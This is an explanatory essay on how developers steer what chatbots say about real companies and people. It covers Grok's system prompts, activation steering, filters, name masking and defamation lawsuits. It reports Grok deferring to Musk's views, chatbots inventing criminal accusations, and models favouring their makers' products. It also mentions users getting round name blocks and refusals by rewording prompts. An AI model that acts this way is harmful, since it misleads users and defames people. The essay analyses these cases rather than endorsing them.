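xAI again changed the prompt. The new version, which Willison (2025) quotes, required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI had also noted in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so it evidently regarded the instruction as a stopgap. An instruction like this can stop a model from looking up its owner's opinion, but any independent analysis then has to come from the same weights as before.

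### How far did the prompts move Grok?

The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify a view on abortion, so the model has to answer from what it has learned, which may not give the result xAI wanted.

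xAI sold businesses a version of Grok that ran without these instructions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, this version gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant in the public version.

The prompts also changed which facts Grok reported. Asked about political violence in June, it answered that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The two answers could both be true, since one concerns deaths and the other the number of incidents, so fact-checking each one might not reveal the slant. On another occasion, Musk disliked Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western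 civilisation and promised to "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reported that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns.

Musk came to think that prompts weren't enough. In July 2025 he wrote on X that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, meaning from pretraining. In June he had announced that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and that xAI would then retrain it on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training. Czopek found that their suggestions included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines caused millions of deaths. Retraining on a rewritten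 corpus would give the new model the opinions of the person or model that rewrote it, and narrow training could also have side effects on the model's other behavior.

Later versions of Grok seem to have shifted politically. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington changed. In 2026, xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes screenshots, shared by Musk, in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether Trump is racist, while ChatGPT and Claude declined to give a yes or no. The company's owner picked these one-word answers to advertise Grok, so they are poor evidence of its political views in general.

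In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations on six systems. Each user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok 3 shifted its answers towards the user's views, whether the user was liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 still did so for conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Timoneda argues that a single average bias score would have missed this change. Developers who rely on a neutrality prompt should therefore test it with users who have revealed their own views, because those views are also part of the model's input.

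It isn't clear whether xAI produced this change by prompting or by training. As Timoneda notes, outsiders usually can't tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced an answer. They may still be able to detect when a prompt has introduced a slant. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested an audit for such slants on Grok 4's published system prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, real prompts as well as short, artificial ones, although this part of the study used only one rewritten prompt.

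### Steering the activations

Activation steering directly changes a model's internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, creating a version that became known as Golden Gate Claude. When users asked for a love story, the model wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

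A developer can steer sentiment by taking the difference between the model's average activations for hostile and friendly texts, as in concept erasure, and adding or subtracting a scaled version of that difference while the model generates text.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) showed in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that a single direction captures much of how models represent sentiment. When they removed it, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. They also found that models store sentiment at commas, names and other parts of the text that have no sentiment of their own. A model reading an angry post could therefore store some of the anger at the word "Tarnwick" and use it when processing later parts of the text.

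Political leaning has similar directions. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had models write in the voice of individual members of the US Congress and trained probes to predict each member's position on a standard liberal-to-conservative scale. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets the models imitated. Shifting the activations of the most predictive attention heads made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* later found a similar effect using questionnaires in other languages.

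### What a projection removes

Removing a direction can also remove facts. Suppose a model's activations for a sentence about Tarnwick are h = (3, 1), and that later layers read the fact of the recall from the first number. The direction for hostility is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The amount of hostility in h is

h · d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

Projection subtracts that amount of d:

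h′ = h − (h · d) d = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

The new activations contain no hostility, since 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. But the first number has fallen from 3 to 1.44, so the layers that read the recall from it now receive less than half the original signal.

The loss occurs because the fact and the hostility share part of a direction. If f is the direction from which the model reads a fact, then

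f · h′ = f · h − (h · d)(f · d)

Here f is (1, 0), so f · d is 0.6 and the loss is 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56. A fact the model reads from (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to d, keeps its value of 1.8.

A developer can reduce the damage by setting hostility to its average, as LEACE does, instead of to zero. If the average text about a heater maker has a hostility of 2, the developer only needs to subtract 0.6 times d, which gives (2.64, 0.52). The fact's value falls only from 3 to 2.64.

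Karvonen and Marks used a version of this method in their hiring tests. They found directions for race and gender from a simple artificial dataset and moved the activations to a neutral point along them. Differences in interview rates usually fell below 1%, even in the realistic prompts where written warnings had failed, and the models' general performance mostly stayed the same. This is the most encouraging result for steering, but it comes from a case where race and gender should never affect the decision. A company's record sometimes should affect an answer, so a developer would have to turn the steering on for questions about Tarnwick's new fan and off for questions about its 2019 heater.

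Stronger steering tends to do more damage to a model's other abilities. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering against a trait at inference reduced it, but also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with toxicity. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways to make models bring a chosen concept into their answers, and prompting worked better than every steering method they tested.

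A general hostility direction also isn't specific to Tarnwick, so removing it could make the model miss real complaints, just as unlearning negative sentiment could. A developer could limit steering to the tokens of the company's name, but the rest of the sentence would still carry its own sentiment, and nobody has shown that this works for a company. Steering also requires access to the activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet don't normally have.

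### Filters and blocked names

An output filter inspects the finished answer and can replace or block it. xAI promised something similar after the MechaHitler posts, saying it would stop hate speech before Grok posted it on X.

Filters for rare faults raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers contain an unfair judgement of a company, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 unfair answers and 999 acceptable ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

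The crudest filter blocks specific names. In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and soon lifted the block. A few other names still stopped the chatbot, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of bribery, and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

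A name block applies to everyone who shares the name, so a block on "David Mayer" would have stopped the chatbot from discussing any of them, whoever prompted it. Some users speculated that it was for a member of the Rothschild family, while others recalled a theatre historian who had been confused with a Chechen militant using his name as an alias. A block also hides harmless and useful facts. If a developer blocked "Tarnwick", a shopper could no longer get the recall warning.

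The block worked only in the ChatGPT app, and the same models still produced the name when developers used them directly. Even in the app, users could presumably get around the block by describing the man without naming him, just as a question about "the firm behind the 2019 heater recall" would avoid a block on "Tarnwick". Brookings found that most chatbots' safeguards against political answers were easy to bypass, although Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer its quizzes.

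A filter can act only on what an answer contains, which is the larger problem for a developer concerned about fair treatment. If a model lists five good heater makers and leaves out Tarnwick, the list contains no hostile words to filter. If it gives Tarnwick's fan a 3 instead of a 4, the score looks ordinary. Detecting either bias would require comparing the answer with what the model would have written about another company, and a developer who makes that comparison might as well use its result directly.

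### Hiding the name

Masking avoids this problem by removing the name before the model reads the text. Ordinary software replaces "Tarnwick" with "Company X" in a safety report, the model rates the report, and the software then attaches the rating to Tarnwick. If Tarnwick and a rival submit reports that are identical once their names are masked, the model receives the same prompt for both, so the probability of each rating is the same for both, whatever the model has learned about either company. No other remedy considered so far guarantees this.

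The guarantee is useful only if the text contains everything that should affect the answer. This is true for a rating based on test results, and for the sentiment of a news story towards the company it describes. In the name-swap tests by Elbouanani and colleagues, hiding the real names did not significantly reduce accuracy.

In the best-known test, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) used a GPT model to judge news headlines about companies, with and without the companies' names, and simulated trading on the results. For headlines from the period covered by the model's training data, trading did better without the names, even though the model could have learned what happened to each company later. Glasserman and Lin concluded that what the model had learned about a company interfered with its judgement of the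 news, and that this did more harm than hindsight did good. The effect was stronger for large companies, about which the model had presumably learned more.

Replacing the name alone may not hide who the text is about. "Company X, which recalled 40,000 heaters in 2019" still identifies Tarnwick, and the name of a product or chief executive might too. Engelberg, Manela and colleagues (2025) had a language model strip every identifying detail it could find from about a million financial news articles. *Entity Neutering* reports that models could then no longer recognise the company or the period in about 90% of the articles. A developer can run the same check by asking the model to guess who Company X is. But a wrong guess doesn't prove that opinions learned from web text have no effect on the rating, since the model may still recognise the kind of company. Stripping out more detail can also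 remove information that the rating needs.

"Company X" is a safer replacement than an invented name like "Northfield Heating", because even fictional politicians' names carried some bias about gender and nationality in the earlier tests.

Replacing the name doesn't help with an open question. "Is Tarnwick a reliable company?" becomes "Is Company X a reliable company?", which nobody can answer. The model needs the name to identify the relevant facts. A developer could have ordinary software look up the company in a safety register first, and then give the model the records without the name. But that would make it a closed task, and the developer would have to decide in advance which records are relevant.

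### Opinions from search results

A model that searches the web, as BlenderBot 3 did, could pick up an opinion about Tarnwick again from the first page of results, even if a developer had completely removed that opinion from its weights.

A week after the MechaHitler posts, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It didn't have one, so it searched the internet and found the meme about its predecessor calling itself MechaHitler. Willison reports that xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in such cases. That was a reasonable fix for the surname question, since the web had no useful information about it. But a model may need to search when asked about a company's safety record, because a recall may have happened after the training data was collected.

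Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate. Parikh later repeated the test on 30 races with web search switched off, to try to separate what the models had learned from what they retrieved. The table gives the results reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

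| | With web search, nearly 500 races | Without web search, 30 races |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% of answers | 3 Democrats, no Republicans, 27 refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Democrat in 97% of answers | 24 Democrats, 1 Republican, 5 refusals |

With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and posts or pages from X appeared in 41%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was in its weights, while Grok's came from its search terms and sources.

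The conclusion about GPT is well supported, since GPT hardly changed without search. Grok's case is less clear because it refused in 27 of the 30 races, and a model can refuse whether or not it has a preference. The models also choose their own search terms. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes and crime, and GPT for healthcare and abortion, so something in the models or their instructions was already influencing what they found. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, and these may have included instructions about politics or sources. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to recommend a candidate when asked directly, although Parikh said that simple prompts got around this.

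Sources can also tilt an answer when nobody intends them to. *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes a test in which Google's AI search was asked what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do about healthcare. The answer cited none of his own pages and drew on other sources, including a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent. The article attributes this to the layout of his website, which made his policies hard for the software to find. A small heater maker with an old website could have the same problem if its critics have clearer pages.

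Some of those pages now come from language models. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines the online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, which AI systems had cited about 356,000 times by March 2026. In one example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that the governor of Ohio signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces him as "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier put the probability that the sentence supports conservatives at almost 0% for Wikipedia and almost 100% for Grokipedia. That certainty seems excessive for a phrase that may be true, but the example shows how one model's wording can reach another model through search, even if the second model's developer filtered its training data carefully.

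A developer can limit a model to trusted sources, but must then decide whose judgements it will read. xAI's instruction of February 2025 filtered sources in this way, and it excluded accurate reports along with any unfair ones. For Tarnwick, the developer might allow safety registers and test laboratories but exclude forums. The shopper would still get the recall warning, but would not hear about a new fault that customers had reported before any laboratory tested for it.

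## What follows for statements about real people and companies?

If Tarnwick's lawyers ask a developer to fix what its chatbot says about the company, they could want any of four things, and each needs a different remedy.

| Request | Example | Remedy that fits best | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a false fact | "A court fined Tarnwick over the recall." | Checking answers against court and safety records | The false association stays in the weights |
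| Drop a true but damaging fact | "Tarnwick recalled 40,000 heaters in 2019." | Filtering the pretraining text, or blocking the subject | Web search brings the fact back |
| Stop an adverse opinion | "Tarnwick is careless." | Consistency training, or an instruction to give the record without a verdict | The model can still infer the opinion from the recall |
| Stop unequal treatment | Tarnwick's fan scores 3 and a rival's scores 4 on identical test results | Hiding the name | Open questions, where the model needs the name |

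Editing a model to correct a false fact can damage true facts about the same name, as the edits to politicians' positions showed. Checking the model's answer against records avoids this problem and works even for a company that only rents the model, but it fails when the records are incomplete.

Filtering works best when the request is to remove a precise fact. A developer should usually refuse such a request from a company that wants its safety problem left out, but a private person who wants a chatbot to stop mentioning a minor conviction from 30 years ago has a much better claim.

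### Fact and opinion in a German court

In 2026 a Munich court had to separate facts from opinions in an AI-written answer. In January someone had searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests for that name. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, answered yes, described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and connected it with other companies' subscription traps. The publisher and a subsidiary sued, and on 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction they sought.

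Under German law, a statement is factual if evidence could show whether it is true. Businesses usually have to tolerate true factual statements, even damaging ones, but not false ones. Opinions can't be true or false, and the law protects even harsh and unreasonable ones, so a court has to weigh the speaker's freedom against the harm to the business. The table shows how the court applied these rules to some of the statements.

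| Statement about the publisher | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has links to certain other companies | Fact | Forbidden, because a sworn statement denied the links and Google offered no evidence for them |
| It demands money from customers who have already paid | Fact | Forbidden, because Google couldn't show that it was true |
| It works with a certain debt collector | Fact | Not forbidden, because the publisher hadn't shown that it was false |
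| It is known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Forbidden, because it rested mainly on the false links |
| It lures customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Forbidden, because no facts supported it |

The second and third rows differ because the burden of proof depends on how damaging a claim is. Google had to prove the seriously damaging claims, and the court didn't accept anonymous customer reviews as proof. A developer whose model learned about a company from forums therefore couldn't defend a damaging factual claim by showing that many people had posted it.

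The court's second reason for forbidding the opinions was that an opinion produced by an algorithm doesn't express anyone's conviction, so Google's interest in publishing it was mainly commercial and counted for less. If other courts agree, a chatbot's opinion of a company will get less protection than the same words from a customer.

"Tarnwick is careless" is easier to defend than anything in the table, because the recall really happened. A German court would still have to weigh the opinion against the harm, and might give it little weight because a model produced it. A model that only described the recall would be safer. The Munich court refused to forbid the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions in a dubious way, on the ground that this was at most a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. (Oddly, the first overview reproduced in the judgment ends with almost exactly those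 words.)

The ruling is interim, and Google said it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar decisions by other German courts. A court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok's account on X from spreading a false statement about the association Campact. A court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may soon settle the matter.

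### How reliable must a correction be?

By the time of the Munich judgment, Google's overviews had changed, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The court still granted the injunction because Google hadn't given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and the court couldn't rule out that the algorithms would produce the old statements again.

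In the terms used for models, Google had suppressed the statements without showing that they couldn't return. Suppose a correction reduces a false statement to one answer in 10,000, and people ask about the company 200 times a day. Over a year the expected number of false answers is

200 × 365 / 10,000 = 7.3

and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^73,000, or about 99.9%. Even confirming that the rate is below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 test answers without a single failure. The Munich injunction allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts impose such fines only for culpable breaches, so a developer with good controls might escape one for a stray repetition.

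Google could have caught the errors more easily. LG München I noted that Google could compare each overview with the pages it drew on, and none of those pages linked the publisher to the other companies. The overview's first source, a law firm's warning, didn't concern the publisher at all. This check works for claims attributed to web pages, but not for answers that a model produces from its weights alone.

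### Defamation in the United States

Under American defamation law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private plaintiffs usually need to prove only negligence. An opinion based on true and disclosed facts is generally safe, so a writer could probably say "Tarnwick is careless, since it had to recall 40,000 heaters" if the recall happened. But the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a speaker can't escape liability by putting "I think" before a false factual claim, so "I think Tarnwick hid the fault for a year" is not safe if Tarnwick did no such thing.

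*Walters v. OpenAI* was apparently the first American lawsuit to claim that a chatbot had defamed someone. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of fraud and embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The journalist had the real complaint and soon recognised that the summary was invented. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

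The decision involved an unusually well-informed reader. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, points out that it leaves open what happens when users don't realise that a chatbot is making things up.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews showed users the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and cited pages that didn't contain it. One customer who read the claim cancelled a $150,000 contract, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages of $110–210 million. It doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it probably won't have to prove actual malice. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota courts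 because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court. No court has yet ruled on whether the overviews were defamatory.

Some false statements come from mixing up people with similar names. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a Bing summary combined the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, joining them with the word "however". Changing the model's opinion of the educator would not have addressed the cause, because the model had attributed another man's crimes to him. The case went to private arbitration in October 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, so it may never produce a public ruling.

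### Robby Starbuck's lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had generated the false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped the case (Claims Journal, 2026) after the two sides settled, and he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI.

He then sued Google for 22 statements dated August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and invented criminal convictions. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google replied publicly that the issues mostly concerned errors it had "addressed in 2023" in Bard, an older chatbot. That reply doesn't fit the dates of the 22 statements.

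On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had decided it after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence about the warnings that users saw. Nobody has yet shown what warnings Google's users saw.

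Of Starbuck's two arguments on actual malice that matter for other developers, the better one is that Google had notice. He says he complained on X in 2023 and 2024, and wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. A plaintiff has to prove that particular people at the company acted with actual malice, which is hard when nobody wrote the words. A complaint might establish the required knowledge if it reached the staff responsible and they could have corrected the model but chose not to. The court hasn't seen the letters, so it doesn't know which statements they listed.

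Starbuck's other argument relies on the chatbot's responses about itself. These allegedly included claims that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people its executives disagreed with, and that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced these claims. Adams wouldn't rule out, before any evidence was in, that the model could understand its own programming. The claims are very weak evidence, because a model that invents criminal convictions can also invent a user count, and models tend to go along with suggestions that users press. Google's training records and logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck may now be able to demand them.

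Section 230, an American statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Google didn't rely on it in its motion to dismiss. Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, who discuss the case in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), think it doesn't cover text that a company's own model generates.

Politicians can apply pressure without suing. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that its open-weight model Gemma had generated a false rape allegation against her, and she accused the company of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions. The removal protected Google from further embarrassment on the site but did not change the model. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface,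 and anyone who had downloaded the weights kept them.

All these American disputes concern false statements of fact. None of the plaintiffs challenged a low rating or an opinion based on true facts, so the cases are of little help with Tarnwick's third and fourth requests.

### Personal data

European data-protection law lets people demand the correction or erasure of data about them without having to prove defamation. It protects only people, so Tarnwick's chief executive could use it but the company couldn't.

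The privacy group noyb tested these rights in April 2024, when it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. That block would be as crude as the name blocks that ChatGPT users discovered later that year.

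A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer of two of his own children, mixed with correct details such as his home town. OpenAI had since connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model and asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. The relearning experiments showed that fine-tuning might change the answer without removing what produced it.

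The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Some developers had argued that a model contains no personal data because its weights are only numbers. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract training data about a person from it, and that ordinary queries could reveal such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

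Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. A model that gives clean answers in a chat window might pass the query test but fail the extraction test, particularly if its weights are public, because suppressing information doesn't erase it. The Board also held that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful unless the developer has properly anonymised it. In serious cases, a regulator could order the developer to erase the whole model. The opinion guides regulators but doesn't decide any particular complaint.

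EU data protection law is hard to apply to opinions. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an assessment of a person can be personal data about them. The statement "Tarnwick's chief executive is careless" could therefore be personal data, but the right to correction assumes a correct version exists. The executive might ask for erasure instead, and the developer could reply that freedom of expression and information limits that right.

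In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a person's credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. EU law restricts such decisions and gives people a right to contest them. A model that rates job applicants could fall under the same rule. A supplier rating usually wouldn't, because the rule protects individuals and most suppliers are companies.

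### Promises of neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued purchasing guidance in December 2025 that requires agencies to write these principles into their contracts and collect documents such as model cards and usage policies.

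The word "intentionally" keeps the order from addressing most of the problem. If a model leans one way because its web text did, the developer may have encoded nothing on purpose. An agency can find an instruction in a system prompt, like the one that told Grok to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump, but it can't identify intent from billions of weights. The order also covers only political and ideological judgments in models the government buys, so it doesn't help a heater maker.

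OpenAI and Anthropic make broader promises. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default and forbids them to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions but plain statements where the evidence is clear. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic is openly committing to suppress opinions, which is more honest than having Claude claim to have no view. Anthropic also asks Claude to judge Anthropic's conduct and products as candidly as it would anyone else's.

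Outsiders can test some of this.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| No intentional partisan slant (US order) | The prompts and documents that the vendor discloses | Whether the developer intended a slant that it didn't document |
| No pursuit of OpenAI's revenue (Model Spec) | Whether answers change when a rival's name replaces OpenAI's | Which training examples or rewards caused a difference |
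| No special weight for Anthropic's interests (constitution) | Whether Claude criticises Anthropic as readily as its rivals | The same, and whether versions used inside the company behave alike |

Any such test covers one version of a model on one set of prompts, and the developer can update both the model and its system prompt the next day.

### Favouring the maker

A developer that can make its model describe Tarnwick more favorably can also make it describe the developer more favorably. It has an obvious motive to do so, since people now ask chatbots which chatbot to buy. BlenderBot 3's insults suggest that in 2022 Meta had made little effort to stop the model from insulting Meta's own chief executive. Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's views, which shows that a model can defer to its owner even when the system prompt doesn't ask it to.

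*DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, is a set of 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, including brand bias, in which a model promotes its developer's products. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google, and concluded that some were explicitly designed to favour their developers' products. The outputs can be evidence of favouritism, but they can't establish that it was designed, because a model may have learned more about its developer's products than about others from the company's documentation and advertising on the web.

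Companies also differ in quality, so a model that ranks its maker first may be right. Comparing models from different makers helps distinguish bias from an accurate ranking. For example, three models could each rate the same description of a privacy policy, once under company A's name and once under company B's.

| Model made by | Rating under A's name | Rating under B's name | Advantage for A |
|---|---|---|---|
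| A | 3.9 | 3.5 | +0.4 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| C | 3.7 | 3.6 | +0.1 |

Company C competes with both A and B, so there is no obvious reason for its model to favour either. If +0.1 reflects the general reputation of A and B, A's model favours its maker by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points, and B's model favours its own by 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3. With only the first two rows, a tester would know that the two models differ by 0.6 points but not which one is biased.

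Advertising adds another motive. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. A tester could check this by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after it starts advertising there. If the brand's share of recommendations rises from 30% to 38%, while the share for similar brands that don't advertise rises from 30% to 31%, 7 points of the increase are unexplained. That wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, because a company that buys advertisements in ChatGPT probably advertises elsewhere too, and the extra publicity may reach the model through search.

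Such tests need many repetitions. In a study published in January 2026 by SparkToro, a market-research company, volunteers gave chatbots the same requests for recommendations nearly 3,000 times and almost never got the same list of brands twice. A single list without Tarnwick therefore means nothing. If Tarnwick appears in 40 of 100 lists and an equally good rival in 60, the gap of 20 percentage points is almost three times its standard error of about 7, which is too large to attribute to chance.

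### Should the criticism stay?

The strongest reason to leave well-supported criticism in a language model is that people rely on it. Someone choosing a building company, for example, would want to know that several customers had won lawsuits against it. Removing that information protects the company but harms its potential customers, who don't know it is missing.

Developers also have an incentive to remove too much, because a company can sue if a model wrongly accuses it of fraud, while someone who needed a true warning will rarely find out that the model left it out. Starbuck's argument about notice, if it succeeds, will give developers good reason to act quickly on complaints about false statements. The easiest way to do that is to soften everything the model says about the person or company, true or false. That would mostly benefit people who can afford lawyers, and a model might describe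 a large manufacturer more favorably than Tarnwick even if the manufacturer's record is worse.

There is also a good case for restraint. A customer who calls Tarnwick careless on a forum is one of many people posting there, and Tarnwick can reply underneath. A popular chatbot may repeat the same criticism to thousands of people in private, where the company can neither see it nor answer. The criticism may also reflect little more than how often angry customers post. The Munich court was right to distinguish such output from a person's considered judgement, though it arguably gave too much weight to commercial motives, which newspapers also have.

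The case for keeping criticism applies mostly to claims that a model can support with facts, and the case for restraint mostly to unsupported verdicts. A developer can respect both by having the model give the recall with its date and source, report what critics and defenders say about it, and leave out "careless" unless the user asks for a judgement. If the user does ask, the model should give its reasons, so that the user can see whether they amount to more than one recall in 2019. The standard should be stricter for private individuals, who seldom have a public role that justifies the scrutiny.

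A developer could still quietly make exceptions for itself or its advertisers. One safeguard is to refuse changes that apply to a single name. If Tarnwick persuades a developer that its model treats old recalls unfairly, the developer should change how the model treats every company's old recalls, including those of its own business partners. Outsiders could then swap Tarnwick's name for another company's and compare the model's answers to check whether the change was a general correction or a favour to Tarnwick.
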